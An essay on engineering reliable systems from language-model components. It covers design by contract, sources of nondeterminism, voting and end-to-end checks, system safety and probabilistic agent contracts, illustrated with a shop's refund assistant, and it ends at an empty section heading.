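# Building Larger Systems from Probabilistic AI Components: Testing, Constraint and Audit

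## What it means to build on a component, and what changes when its outputs vary

Software engineers build large programs out of smaller parts called components, many of which somebody else wrote. The rest of the system uses a component without knowing its internals, through an interface that defines what the component accepts, what it returns and how other code calls it. Engineers now also use language models, which generate text piece by piece, as components that read letters or choose the next step in a business process. A language model is a probabilistic component, meaning that its output for a given input may vary, or that nobody can list its outputs in advance. Engineers developed most of their habits for relying on components while working with parts that do not behave this way.

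Programmers ordinarily build on a component without reading its code. For example, the author of a payroll program that has to print employees in alphabetical order calls a sorting routine from a standard library. She relies on two facts: the routine returns the same names it was given, and the names are in order. The library's maintainers can change the sorting method without breaking her program, as long as both facts stay true. The sorting routine in turn relies on the operating system for memory, and the operating system relies on the processor. Each of these is a layer, a level of the system that uses the levels below it and does not depend on those above.

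### How engineers came to rely on parts they had not written

At a NATO conference in October 1968, McIlroy of Bell Telephone Laboratories complained that programmers starting on a compiler asked which table mechanism to build, never which one to use. His paper, *Mass Produced Software Components* (1969), called for catalogues of standard routines instead. For example, a catalogue would need 300 sine routines to cover ten levels of precision, two number formats, five ranges of argument and three degrees of error checking. He thought a supplier could generate most of them from a few models. He wanted buyers to be able to safely treat each routine as a black box. How far this came true is debatable. *Software Components* (2004) describes Unix commands connected by pipes as the closest programmers had come to a library of small reusable parts, and offers little hope of getting closer.

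A black box also depends on a good choice of what to put inside it. Parnas (1972), in *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules*, compared two ways of dividing a small program into modules. The program takes a set of lines, forms every rotation of the words in each line and prints all the rotations alphabetically. In the conventional division, each module was one processing step and depended on how the text was stored in memory, so changing the storage format meant changing every module. In the alternative, one module stored the text and gave the others functions for fetching a character or counting words, so the same change affected only that module.

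Parnas called his criterion information hiding, in which each module hides one design decision from the others and its interface reveals as little as possible about how it works. The alphabetising module could sort everything at the start or find each line on demand, and its users could not tell which. Parnas criticised his own design for revealing too much, because it fixed the order of the rotations, which no user needed, and so ruled out some implementations that would have worked. The same paper defines layers through the relation "uses". Modules form a hierarchy when that relation runs in one direction without loops, so that an engineer can run the lowest module without the others.

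After the 1968 talk, a listener named Gill asked what a software contract would look like. *Applying "Design by Contract"* (Meyer, 1992) answers with the example of a courier in Paris. The client must hand over a parcel that weighs at most 5 kg and measures no more than 2 metres in any dimension, and must pay 100 francs. In return, the courier must deliver it within four hours. If the parcel weighs 6 kg, the courier has no obligation to deliver it.

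Design by contract applies this to code. A precondition is what must be true when a program calls a routine. A postcondition is what the routine guarantees on return, provided the precondition held. An invariant is a property that every object of a given type has from its creation, and that every routine available to outside callers must preserve. *ET*, a tutorial for Meyer's programming language Eiffel, gives the example of a bank deposit, where the caller supplies a non-negative amount and the routine updates the list of deposits and the balance.

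Under the contract, a broken precondition is a bug in the caller, and a broken postcondition is a bug in the routine. Meyer concluded, against much textbook advice, that caller and routine should not both check the same condition, because redundant checks add code and so more places for errors. On this view, a violation always means the program has a bug, so it is never a case to plan for.

### A refund assistant

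Suppose an online shop wants to automate refunds. A language model reads the customer's message and the order record and proposes a refund, giving the order, the amount and the reason. A second model reviews the proposal, and ordinary code issues the payment. The shop is the integrator, the party that builds a system from components, and the company that provides the models is the supplier.

The shop sets two requirements. The refund amount must never exceed the price paid, and the decision must be right under the shop's refund policy in at least 99% of cases, which allows up to 100 wrong decisions in every 10,000.

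A classical contract can express the price cap. The routine that pays refunds has a precondition that the refund is no more than the customer paid, so for an €80 kettle, a refund of €80 satisfies it and one of €800 does not. The shop can add an invariant that refunds on an order never total more than its price, which prevents a second €80 refund for the same kettle. Meyer would make the caller responsible for guaranteeing the precondition. But here the refund amount comes from a language model, and nobody can show by reading the model that it will respect the cap, so ordinary code has to check the amount before the shop pays.

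The 99% is harder to check, because the shop cannot compare two numbers to determine whether a customer whose kettle "stopped working after a while" was owed a refund. A wrong decision is not a bug in Meyer's sense, since the shop expects some, so a contract for such a component has to be written in terms of rates. There is also no faulty line of code to find. *Generative Computing and the Future of AI Software Development*, the abstract of an IBM Research talk at ICML, attributes this to the structure of language models, which spread their capabilities over billions of undifferentiated parameters, so engineers cannot isolate one unit of behaviour and verify it. The abstract recommends IBM's own alternative, small trainable modules with defined inputs and outputs, but gives no figures for how well they work, which makes its recommendation harder to accept than its explanation.

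### Testable, constrainable, auditable

A component is testable when a tester can judge whether it behaved correctly. For the sorting routine, a few lines of code can do this by comparing each name with the next and checking that none is missing. The result will also be the same tomorrow. Ordinary testing relies heavily on this repeatability, as the AI Alliance's *Testing Problems Caused by Generative AI Nondeterminism* explains, because when a test that passed yesterday fails today, testers can conclude that somebody broke something.

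Conventional programs also have unpredictable parts, such as database lookups and random identifiers. These are mostly at the edges of the program, and testers replace them with stand-ins that return fixed values. If testers replace the language model in the refund assistant in the same way, the test covers everything except the refund decision. This kind of problem predates language models. Adrian Cockcroft told the AI Alliance's Dean Wampler that Netflix had a similar one around 2008, when every viewer saw different recommendations from a catalogue that kept changing, and that the company had to build new tools for its testers.

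A component is constrainable when somebody can enforce limits on it from outside, regardless of how it works inside. An operating system can stop a sorting routine that runs too long, or deny it access to the network. The price cap is such a limit on the refund model's output. The shop could also limit the model's operating conditions by sending it only the types of order the shop has tested it on. Operating conditions are the range of inputs and situations for which the shop has evidence and permits the model's use. Such limits can hold even where testing is weak, as the cap does when nobody has examined the model's judgement.

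A component is auditable when someone other than its builder can later establish what it did, which version ran and what input it received. The version number and input are enough to audit the sorting routine, because anyone can rerun it and get the same list. But if the shop kept only the customer's message from a refund decided in March, a rerun in June may give a different proposal. The audit record therefore has to hold the original proposal and everything the model received. Engineers disagree about whether a component needs all three properties before anyone builds on it.

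### Four sources of unpredictability

People who call a language model nondeterministic may mean that its outputs come from random sampling, that small changes in the input can change the result, that it does things nobody specified, or that its supplier can replace it without notice. The usual advice, to set the sampling temperature to zero, addresses at most the first of these.

#### Random sampling

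A language model writes in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each step it computes a score $z_i$ for every token in its vocabulary, and a formula turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Here $T$ is the temperature. A piece of software called the decoder then draws one token at random according to these probabilities. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, work through a toy customer-support agent whose next token selects one of four actions, with scores of 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. Only the temperature differs between the rows:

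| Temperature | Look up the order | Escalate | Ask a question | Deny the request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 0.453 | 0.255 | 0.214 | 0.079 |
| 1.0 | 0.637 | 0.202 | 0.142 | 0.019 |
| 0.5 | 0.869 | 0.087 | 0.043 | 0.001 |

At temperature 1, this agent denies the request in 1.9% of runs on identical input. If denial is the wrong answer, those runs alone are enough to miss a 99% requirement. Lower temperatures shift probability towards the highest-scoring token. At exactly zero the formula would divide by zero, so software usually takes the highest-scoring token every time instead of drawing one at random.

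Repeated runs can differ even at temperature zero. In September 2025, for *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, Thinking Machines ran one prompt about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at that setting on Qwen3-235B, a large open model, and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

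The cause is rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order of additions affects the result. For example, $(0.1 + 10^{20}) - 10^{20}$ gives 0, while $0.1 + (10^{20} - 10^{20})$ gives 0.1. A server processes requests in batches, whose size depends on how many people are using the service at that moment. Graphics processors use a different order of additions for different batch sizes, as *LLM-42* (2026) also describes. When two tokens have almost equal scores, the last digits determine which one is selected, so a customer's refund could in principle depend on how busy the server was.

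How often this happens depends on the set-up. In *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026) ran each text through a model with half a billion parameters, first alone and then in a batch of 32. The top-scoring token changed at 62 of 32,640 steps, or 0.19%. All 62 changes occurred in the 4.3% of steps where the top two scores were less than 0.05 apart.

At 0.19% per token, about 32% of 200-token replies would contain at least one change, assuming changes occur independently. In a separate test on school mathematics problems, 53.8% of the generated answers differed somewhere between the two batch sizes. These are small models, and a difference in wording does not necessarily change the final answer. In the same experiments, one model showed no effect at a text length of 512 tokens for any batch size tried, but did at 384 tokens for some of them, so an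 engineer who tested only at 512 would have wrongly concluded that the model was deterministic.

Engineers can also remove the rounding effect, but doing so slows the model down. Thinking Machines got 1,000 identical texts by using low-level routines that add in the same order at every batch size. In a speed test on a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 42 seconds with these routines instead of 26. A company that runs its own model can accept this slowdown, but one that rents a model over the network usually has no control over the batching, as Hydari and Iqbal note, and fixing the random seed does not help.

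#### Sensitivity to the input

Even if the shop ensures that the same input always gives the same output, a reworded message is a different input. "The kettle arrived broken" and "Kettle arrived, broken" could lead to different refunds even when the system always chooses the highest-scoring token, because the rewording changes the scores and a different token may score highest.

The shop may also be changing the input without noticing. The text that reaches the model can include retrieved documents, stored memory, a list of tools and the current policy, and Hydari and Iqbal count each of these as a source of variation. Two runs on the same customer message may therefore give the model different inputs. To repeat a call, the shop has to keep all of its input the same.

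#### Behaviour nobody specified

The shop's policy probably doesn't cover a customer who writes in verse or asks for the refund on somebody else's card. A conventional interface would reject most input like this, but a language model accepts almost any text and can return almost any text. The AI Alliance calls this openness a bad idea for robust design, but also useful because it lets the model make sense of an ambiguous message. It recommends hiding the model behind a narrower interface and filtering its output.

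Meyer's routines also have no required behavior when their preconditions aren't met. But a sorting routine that receives a photograph will normally stop with an error, whereas the language model may well respond to an invalid input with a fluent refund proposal. At temperature zero it will tend to produce the same proposal each time, which makes the fault easier to reproduce but doesn't remove it.

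#### Silent change by the supplier

A supplier can put a different model behind an unchanged name and interface. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) cites earlier work that compares outputs to detect whether a provider has switched to a cheaper or less precise version. Such a check would make little sense if the switch were visible through the interface. The temperature setting does not affect this, because it controls how the decoder picks from the scores, not which model computes them.

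Meyer's rule is that a replacement may require less of its callers or guarantee more, but never the reverse. A new model can be better on average and still break that rule by mishandling a type of refund that the old one got right. If the shop measured its 99% on the old model, that figure may not hold for the new one.

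## Whether the three requirements must be met first

The shop has to decide how much to establish about its refund model before building anything on it. Engineers who say that a component must first be testable, constrainable and auditable could be making any of three claims, and each would take different evidence to refute.

On the strict reading, the model must have all three properties without help from the code around it. A single sound system built on a model that lacks one of them would refute that reading.

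On the system-level reading, the model and the checks around it must have the properties as a whole. The shop could then use a model that sometimes proposes too large a refund, because the price cap blocks the payment. This reading would be wrong if a system did its job acceptably even though nobody could test, limit or audit it as a whole.

If the requirements can be deferred, the shop may launch the assistant and meet them while customers are using it. Deferral would fail where the harm can't be undone by the time the evidence arrives, or where the evidence can't be collected later. Audit is an example of the second problem, because the shop cannot recover inputs it did not store. The shop can therefore defer testing and perhaps some limits, but not record-keeping.

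### The case for meeting them first

In *Specifications*, Stoica, Zaharia and colleagues (2024) list five things engineers can do with ordinary components: verify that they work, debug them when they don't, combine them, reuse them elsewhere and let them make decisions unsupervised. The paper argues that all five depend on a specification, which describes what a component should do and how to check its output.

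Their example is a database query engine whose optimiser component rearranges queries to run faster. The optimiser's specification requires the results to stay the same, so a tester can check whether a rearrangement changed them. When the engine returns a wrong result, engineers compare each component's output with its specification until they find the faulty component, then repeat this with its parts. Without specifications, they would have nothing to compare the outputs with.

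Systems that make decisions without human supervision need the most precise specifications. A user can restart most software after a crash, but anti-lock brakes must not fail at all. Stoica and colleagues also list failures of deployed language models, including an Air Canada chatbot that misinformed a customer about whether a ticket was eligible for a refund. The airline eventually had to honour the chatbot's incorrect policy. Stoica and colleagues suggest writing down the policies so that software can check answers against them.

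This argument does not support the strict reading, however, for two reasons given in the same paper. The first is that an unambiguous specification can describe a random system. Suppose customers join a queue at random at an average rate of $\lambda = 4$ per minute, and a clerk can serve an average of $\mu = 5$ per minute. Nobody can predict when a given customer will leave, but under the standard model the average time in the system is $1/(\mu-\lambda)$, or one minute, and a tester can check that statistically. The shop's 99% is a specification of the same kind. The second reason is that text editors and even databases get by with weaker specifications, because a crash does little harm and a restart usually fixes it.

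In *Correctness, confidence, and context*, a keynote written for a software engineering conference in July 2026, Shaw (2026) raises a more serious problem. Safety engineers often follow the V-model, in which they break a system's requirements into increasingly detailed ones, then check and assemble the components step by step until they have the whole system. Different companies may supply the components, and each relies on precise specifications from the others. Shaw cites Philip Koopman's argument that machine learning breaks this process because it is probabilistic rather than rigorous. She concludes that the statistical foundation of language models cannot support the hard assurances that safety engineering needs.

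Safety engineering already allows for components that sometimes fail, so probability alone does not rule out a language model. Dietterich's *Integrating machine learning into safety-critical systems* (2025) includes estimating the likelihood and severity of each harm among the steps of traditional safety engineering. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) describes the field's aim as a "societally acceptable level of safety", which is not the same as zero risk. Engineers can assess a valve that sticks once in 100,000 operations this way. The difficulty with a language model is probably that its error rate may change when customers write differently or the supplier modifies the model, so an engineer has no stable number to put into the risk estimate.

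Shaw does not recommend a ban either. She wants developers to aim for "sufficient correctness", which means deciding for each application how much confidence each important property needs, then choosing the most cost-effective techniques that provide it. This approach does not require the component to provide that confidence by itself.

### The case against: reliable systems from unreliable parts

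The blog post *But LLMs are not deterministic!* bluntly states the opposing view, that all engineering consists of combining unreliable components into reliable systems. Its examples include caches and the scheduling of parallel tasks, both of which behave unpredictably inside computers that people trust. Kang and Shaw (2024) add in *tl;dr* that most conventional components are also opaque in practice, since their users often cannot get the code, and that cloud services change without notice. Applying the strict reading consistently would mean giving up much of the software already in use.

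#### Voting

The mathematical version of this view comes from von Neumann's 1952 lectures, *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, published in 1956. He considered machines in which every part gives the wrong output with probability $\varepsilon$. Without error correction, such parts lose information quickly. A memory element with a 1% chance of error in each cycle has only a 57% chance of holding its original content after 100 cycles, barely better than chance.

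His remedy was to run three copies of a machine and pass their outputs to a part that takes the majority. If each copy is wrong with probability $\eta$, independently of the others, and the majority part itself errs with probability $\varepsilon$, then the final output is wrong with probability

$$\eta^* = \varepsilon + (1-2\varepsilon)(3\eta^2 - 2\eta^3)$$

The expression $3\eta^2 - 2\eta^3$ is the probability that at least two of the three copies are wrong. If each copy is wrong 5% of the time, a perfect majority part reduces the error rate to 0.7%, while one that errs 1% of the time reduces it to 1.7%. In this design, the output can never be more reliable than the last part that handles it. Repeated voting keeps errors under control only if $\varepsilon$ is below 1/6, and above that the output approaches chance.

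Von Neumann also found a way around the limit set by the last part, by sending every signal along a large bundle of lines. He calculated that if parts failed 0.5% of the time, a computer with 2,500 vacuum tubes would need about 14,000 lines in place of each single line to run eight hours between errors. He called this impractical for the technology of his day.

The calculation also requires errors to be independent, but von Neumann thought it more realistic to assume that malfunctions depend on each other and on the state of the machine. Three language models that read "stopped working after a while" may all misjudge it in the same way, and three copies of one model at temperature zero will nearly always agree. If the copies always fail together, voting leaves a 5% error rate unchanged.

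Von Neumann showed that parts need not be reliable, but somebody still has to test them, because an engineer who uses this method also has to know $\varepsilon$ and $\eta$ at least roughly.

#### Checking at the ends

Computer networks deliver data reliably over links that lose some of it. In *End-to-End Arguments in System Design* (1984), Saltzer, Reed and Clark use the example of sending a file from one computer to another to explain why the decisive check belongs at the ends of such a system. The disk may return wrong data, the software may copy it wrongly, the processor or memory may have a momentary fault, the network may lose or alter a packet (a small piece of the file), and either computer may crash. A perfect network would remove only one of these five threats.

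They therefore recommend that B store the file, read it back from its own disk and calculate a checksum, a short number that almost always changes if the data changes. B sends the checksum to A, which compares it with the checksum of the original. If the two differ, the transfer starts again. This check catches errors from every source, so improving the network affects only speed, not correctness. Some checking along the way is still worthwhile for speed, because on a network that loses one packet in 100, a file of 100 packets arrives complete only 37% of the time and one of 1,000 packets almost never does.

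Programmers at M.I.T. worked without the final check. Their network verified a checksum on each hop between gateways, the computers that connect one local network to another, and they assumed this made transmission reliable. But nothing protected the data while a gateway was storing it, and one faulty gateway swapped two bytes about once in every million bytes it passed on. Over time it corrupted source files of an operating system, and the owners had to find the errors by comparing the files with old listings by hand.

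The same argument applies to duplicates. A network can discard a packet that arrives twice, but a request that a user submits twice travels as two different messages, and only the application can recognise the repetition. A customer who complains to the refund assistant about one kettle in two differently worded emails creates the same problem, and the shop's limit on total refunds per order catches it at payment.

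Saltzer and colleagues also offer some support for the deferred reading. A bank audits its accounts anyway, and the audit will find low-level data errors as well as withdrawals from the wrong account, so the bank may sensibly prefer a cheap method that makes data errors rare to an expensive one that eliminates them. But this works only because the bank has kept records from the start.

### Where the analogies break down

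A lost packet is easy to detect and does limited harm. The receiver checks for missing packets and mismatched checksums, and the sender retransmits any packet that was lost or damaged, which takes a little time. The second attempt usually succeeds because whatever damaged the first packet is unlikely to happen again.

A wrong refund decision may have none of these properties. The checksum works because A still has the original file, but the shop has no correct decision to compare the model's proposal with. If it had a list of correct decisions for every possible message, it would not need the model. Kang and Shaw make a similar point about generative AI in general. A wrong proposal also reads as fluently as a right one, and asking the model again may produce the same misreading. The harm depends on what the rest of the system allows the proposal to cause, and for refunds it is limited only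 because ordinary code enforces the price cap.

The strongest example in *But LLMs are not deterministic!* is programming, where a developer can run the generated code and compare the result with what she wanted. This is a fairly good end-to-end check. The analogy with networks holds for tasks with such a check and gets weaker as the check gets weaker.

Fowler (2025) notes in *Some thoughts on LLMs and Software Development* that structural engineers build in tolerance for factors they cannot measure, and he thinks language models may be the point at which software engineers have to do the same. Tolerances work for a beam because its strength is a quantity. A designer who is unsure whether a beam will hold 10 tonnes or 12 can plan for a load of 5. But a decision to refuse a refund is either right or wrong, so it cannot be given a safety margin in the same way.

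The shop can leave a margin on the error rate instead, for example by demanding 99.5% in tests when it needs 99%. This protects it against the kinds of variation included in the tests. It gives less protection against a new model from the supplier, who can replace the old one overnight while it is in use, as a steel company cannot do with the beams in an occupied building.

Fowler also says that anyone who asks a language model for a number should ask at least three times, to get some sense of the variation, and that nobody should ask a model for a number that ordinary code can calculate. The shop could therefore let the model decide whether the customer is owed a refund and have code calculate the amount from the order.

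These cases refute the strict reading. For example, engineers build on network links even though a link keeps no record of the packets it drops. The cases do not refute the system-level reading, because in every successful case engineers knew roughly how the parts failed or had a check elsewhere that caught the failures.

### Good components in an unsafe system

Even a system whose components all meet the requirements can be dangerous. The trade magazine *Control* reported Leveson saying that accidents increasingly happen "even though nothing failed". In *A Powerful New Approach to Safety Engineering* (2024), she asks engineers to enforce constraints on how the whole system behaves instead of concentrating on making components more reliable. Her book *Engineering a Safer World*, as quoted in *System safety engineering* (2014), holds that safety is a property of the whole system and that engineers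 must control it at that level.

Shaw retells an example that Leveson published in 1986. A computer controlled a chemical reactor by adding small amounts of catalyst, which determined how intense the reaction was. If a fault occurred, the computer was required to leave all controlled variables as they were. The system engineers had used "controlled variables" to mean the temperature and pressure in the reactor, but the programmers had understood the term to mean software values such as the valve setting. When a fault occurred just after the computer had opened the catalyst valve, the computer left the valve open, as programmed, and the reactor overheated.

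Kang and Shaw describe a similar misunderstanding behind the 1993 accident of Lufthansa Flight 2904, in which two people died and 56 were injured. The software used wheel speed to tell whether the plane was on the ground, and would not activate reverse thrust until it was. On a wet runway the wheels aquaplaned, and the plane overran the end. They also cite a National Academies study that attributes only 3% of software accidents to bugs in the software.

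Something similar could happen at the shop. Suppose the refund model approves a refund for a customer who has promised to send the kettle back, and the returns software closes any case once the shop has paid. Both components do what their contracts require, but nobody asks the customer for the kettle. A test of the refund model would not reveal this, however many messages the test included.

Leveson's argument implies that the three requirements are insufficient, but not that they are unnecessary. It also weakens the case for voting, since three copies of the reactor program would all have left the valve open. In their Carnegie Mellon University course *Machine Learning in Production*, Kaestner and Vasilescu (2025) teach an approach that accounts for both points. Students treat the model as an unreliable component, use hazard analysis to anticipate how its mistakes could affect the system,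 and then design ways to reduce the harm.

### What an integrator has to decide

How much an integrator should establish in advance depends on how severe an error would be, whether anyone could reverse it and whether anyone would notice it. Kang and Shaw's rule of thumb for severity is to prevent failures with serious consequences and to detect and repair the rest. Some uses therefore need very little established in advance. Someone who asks a model for a poem about a white horse can read it and throw it away, and needs no audit record. Such uses are counterexamples to the system-level reading if that reading is meant to cover every use.

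Whether an error can be reversed may depend on how a component is used rather than on the component itself. Saltzer and colleagues compare a live telephone call with a recorded voice message. If the network loses a fragment of speech during the call, the listener can ask the speaker to repeat it. Someone playing back the message cannot do that, so the same loss matters more.

Harm can also continue after a quick repair. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike distributed a faulty configuration file that Shaw says caused outages on 8.5 million Windows systems. The company found the flaw within hours and sent a correction, but staff had to restart many machines by hand, and the disruption lasted for days.

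The table applies these questions to the refund assistant and to a hypothetical learned model that sets the catalyst valve in a reactor like Leveson's.

| Error | Severity | Can anybody reverse it? | Will anybody notice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant refuses a refund it owes | Customer loses up to the price | Yes, the shop can pay later | Probably, because the customer complains |
| Assistant pays a refund it does not owe | Shop loses up to the price | Sometimes, with effort | Probably not, unless staff check |
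| Model adds too much catalyst | Reactor may overheat | Possibly not | Perhaps, but too late |

Before it launches the assistant, the shop needs the price cap, complete records and a test large enough to suggest that 99% accuracy is realistic. It can then finish measuring accuracy on real customers while staff review a sample of decisions. The sample has to include approvals, because customers will report wrongful refusals but have no reason to report refunds they didn't deserve. If all 100 permitted errors in 10,000 decisions were undeserved €80 refunds, the shop would lose €8,000, which it may consider acceptable. But the loss could be far larger if customers discovered a phrase that reliably produces a refund, so a daily limit on total refunds would also be sensible. The shop would have to reconsider all of this before using the assistant for €5,000 orders. Shaw warns that successful products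 tend to take on new responsibilities in this way.

The reactor's operator must meet all three requirements before the model controls the valve, because the model's first serious error could cause an accident. The operator needs tests across the permitted range of temperatures and pressures, a separate mechanism that closes the valve whatever the model does, and records from the beginning. The operator could safely gather some of the evidence by letting the model recommend settings while the existing controller runs the plant.

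Human supervision may not make up for gaps in this evidence, because automation can make it less effective. Shaw once visited a chemical plant that had just moved its monitoring into a central control room. Experienced operators used to anticipate problems by noticing a new smell or a change in sound as they walked around the plant, which they could no longer do from the control room.

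## Specifying a component whose outputs cannot be listed

Before the shop can test its refund model, it has to write down what counts as a right decision. It cannot list every message with its answer, because customers can describe a broken kettle in more ways than anyone could collect. Programmers have this problem with much simpler functions too, and they solve it by stating conditions that a right answer must meet. *Talk is Cheap, Logic is Hard* (2026) gives the example of a function that finds the largest number in a list. The precondition is that the list is not empty. The postcondition is that the returned number is in the list and that no number in the list is larger. A tester can use these conditions to check the function on any non-empty list without knowing the answer beforehand.

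The shop can write a similar postcondition for the refund amount, but it has to specify the decision itself differently.

### Stating the task and checking the answer

Stoica and colleagues distinguish a statement specification, which describes what a task should accomplish, from a solution specification, which describes how to verify an output. For the task "solve $x^3 - x = 0$", the equation serves as both, because anyone can check an answer by substituting it into the equation. The question "What is the longest river in the world?" is a clear statement, but most people who ask it have no way to tell that "Mississippi" is wrong.

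A task can also be described vaguely but still be easy to check. Suppose a developer asks for a program that counts the word "The" in a file, without saying whether "the" counts too. If she supplies a few files with the correct counts, she can check any program immediately. The counts also show whether to include "the", provided at least one file contains it.

Stoica and colleagues suggest finding ambiguities by generating several answers to the same prompt and comparing them. The shop could try this on its refund policy. If the model approves a refund for the kettle that "stopped working after a while" in half the runs and refuses it in the other half, the policy may not define how long a fault can take to appear. But different answers don't prove that a prompt is ambiguous. A clear prompt can have more than one correct answer, as when two driving routes are equally fast, and a language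 model's answers also vary through random sampling, so someone still has to read the policy to check whether it is ambiguous.

The refund decision is like the river question. The shop can state the rule in one sentence ("approve the refund if the policy allows it"), but checking an answer means reading the message and applying the policy again.

### Assumptions and guarantees

A specification also has to state when it applies. An assume-guarantee contract is a pair $(A, G)$, where $A$ is what the component assumes about its inputs and surroundings, and $G$ is what it guarantees whenever $A$ holds. This resembles classical design by contract, but it can cover a component's behaviour over a whole run as well as in a single call. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) gives the example of a refund agent that assumes a policy service supplies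 valid authorisation, and guarantees to issue refunds only within the authorised limit.

A component satisfies the contract if all its possible behaviours lie in

$$G \cup \overline{A}$$

which means that in every run either the guarantee holds or the assumption fails. If the policy service supplies invalid data, the agent therefore satisfies the contract whatever it does. Xiao and colleagues call a contract compatible if at least one environment could meet its assumptions, but this is a low bar. A contract that assumes every customer writes a truthful and complete message would pass it, and no shop has such customers.

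Xiao and colleagues report failed assumptions separately from broken guarantees, which helps locate faults. If the order database lists the €80 kettle at €800 and the model proposes an €800 refund, the shop should repair the database. If the database lists it at €80 and the model still proposes €800, the fault is in the model.

A customer's request for a refund is a trigger inside the guarantee, not an assumption in this sense. The guarantee is that whenever a customer asks for a refund, the component eventually responds. While the request is pending, the component has neither kept nor broken the guarantee, but it breaks the guarantee if the session ends without a response.

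#### Connecting components

Engineers can connect components so that one component's guarantee satisfies the next one's assumption. *Computing GR(1) Assume–Guarantee Contracts* (Narter, Zhao and Incer, 2026) gives the example of an emergency-braking system, in which a supervisor reads the distance to any obstacle and sends speed commands to the vehicle. The vehicle component assumes that the supervisor will keep returning to the command to move, and guarantees that its speed stays within 0.5 m/s of the command. The supervisor guarantees to keep returning to that command, provided that the road keeps clearing. No component can guarantee that the road will clear, so this becomes an assumption of the whole system.

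*Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) states the general condition that the first component's postcondition, together with any condition on the handoff, must logically imply the second component's precondition. At the shop, the code that checks the price cap guarantees what the payment code assumes, so the payment code needs no guarantee from the refund model.

Contracts written this way can also expose missing steps. In the earlier example, the returns software closed a case as soon as the shop had paid, although the customer still had the kettle. It relied on the assumption that the customer had returned the item or did not need to. An engineer checking which component guaranteed this would have found that none did.

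Meyer's rule that a replacement may not require more than the old component applies here too. If the supplier's new model needs a delivery date in the order record and the old one did not, then before switching, the shop has to establish that the date is always there.

### Adding probability

The contracts described so far are either satisfied or broken in a given run. Bhardwaj and colleagues restate a probabilistic contract from Bhardwaj's earlier preprint. It divides rules into hard and soft ones. A single violation of a hard rule breaches the contract, but an agent may break soft rules to a limited extent or for a limited time.

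Let $C_{\text{hard}}(t)$ and $C_{\text{soft}}(t)$ be the shares of hard and soft rules that the agent keeps at step $t$ of a session. The agent $(p, \delta, k)$-satisfies the contract if, given that the preconditions hold at the start,

$$\Pr\big[C_{\text{hard}}(t) = 1 \text{ at every step } t\big] \ge p$$

$$\Pr\big[\text{whenever } C_{\text{soft}}(t) < 1-\delta,\ \text{it returns to at least } 1-\delta \text{ within } k \text{ steps}\big] \ge p$$

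Suppose the refund assistant has five soft rules about matters such as tone and length, with $\delta = 0.2$ and $k = 2$. It is allowed to break one of the five at any time. If it breaks two, it has two more steps to return to following at least four.

Even hard rules hold only with probability $p$. At $p = 0.99$, up to one session in 100 may contain a hard violation, so if the price cap relied on this definition alone, the shop would be accepting up to 100 overpayments in 10,000 sessions. Violations also become more likely as sessions get longer. If an agent has a 0.1% chance of breaking a hard rule at each step, independently, it completes 10 steps without a violation 99.0% of the time, but 20 steps only 98.0% of the time. The two conditions also apply separately, so an agent can meet each at $p = 0.99$ and yet satisfy both in only 98% of sessions.

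The definition suits rules that software can check at every step. "The decision is right under the policy" is not one of them, because the shop finds out whether a decision was right only when a person reviews the case.

This framework comes from a preprint, and other authors use its notation differently. *AgentAssay* (2026) describes an agent as satisfying the contract if its observed success rate over $k$ consecutive observations exceeds $p$ and a measure of behavioural drift stays below $\delta$. Here $k$ is a number of observations, not a time limit for repairs, and $\delta$ limits a different quantity. An integrator who receives such a claim from a supplier should ask which definition the supplier used.

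### Replacing the right answer with a class of outcomes

More than one response to a customer can be acceptable. If a message doesn't mention which of two kettles broke, the assistant could ask the customer or pass the case to staff. Song (2026), in *Agentic Behavior Engineering*, another preprint, therefore defines a behaviour contract with five parts:

$$b = (C, I, A, V, G)$$

$C$ is the context, including the caller's authority and the evidence the component needs, and $I$ is the range of requests it accepts. $A$ is the class of acceptable outcomes, any of which satisfies the contract. $V$ is the verdict, a procedure for grading what the component did. $G$ limits time, cost and tool use, and sets absolute security prohibitions. The letters $A$ and $G$ no longer mean assumption and guarantee.

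The verdict combines checks in ordinary code with grading by a language model that people have calibrated against expert judgements. It can be pass, fail or indeterminate. For safety rules, and for rules about when to withhold a decision, Song counts an indeterminate verdict as a failure. For quality rules, Song reports indeterminate verdicts separately and leaves them out of the score, and this omission can make a component look better than it is. Suppose staff review 10,000 refund decisions and cannot settle 500 of them. If 95 of the other 9,500 are wrong, the component scores 99%, but if all 500 unsettled decisions were also wrong, the true figure would be about 94%. The contract should therefore limit the number of unsettled cases.

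Song also requires components to distinguish missing evidence from evidence of absence. One demonstration uses an ordinary program, with no language model, that divides a demand for 600 kW between two data centres. One centre had 400 kW available, and the record for the other was missing. A version written in a common programming style treated the missing record as zero capacity and reported a shortage of 200 kW. A second version reported that it had insufficient evidence and named the missing record. The shop's assistant could make the first version's mistake by concluding, after a database timeout, that the customer had received no earlier refund.

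The contract should specify what a component does when it cannot decide. Song distinguishes abstaining because evidence is missing, escalating a decision to a responsible person, and asking the caller to clarify an ambiguous request. If the shop recorded all three as "no decision", it could not tell whether to repair its database or redesign its contact form.

*Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) describes a research system in which two agents got into a loop of clarification requests that ran unnoticed for eleven days and cost $47,000. The paper's contracts set separate budgets for resources such as tokens, calls, time and money, and the run ends when any one of them is exhausted.

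Their method for judging success is less suitable for refunds. Each condition has a weight, and a component fulfills the contract when the weights of the conditions it satisfies add up to at least a set threshold. If the price cap had a weight of 0.2 out of 1 and the threshold were 0.8, a component could break the cap and still fulfill the contract. The shop should keep its hard rules out of the weighted total.

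Song provides little evidence that the full method improves real agents. The data-centre demonstration contains no language model, the numbers in the other case study are invented, and Song states that neither is a controlled experiment. The five parts are still a useful checklist for writing a contract.

### The refund contract

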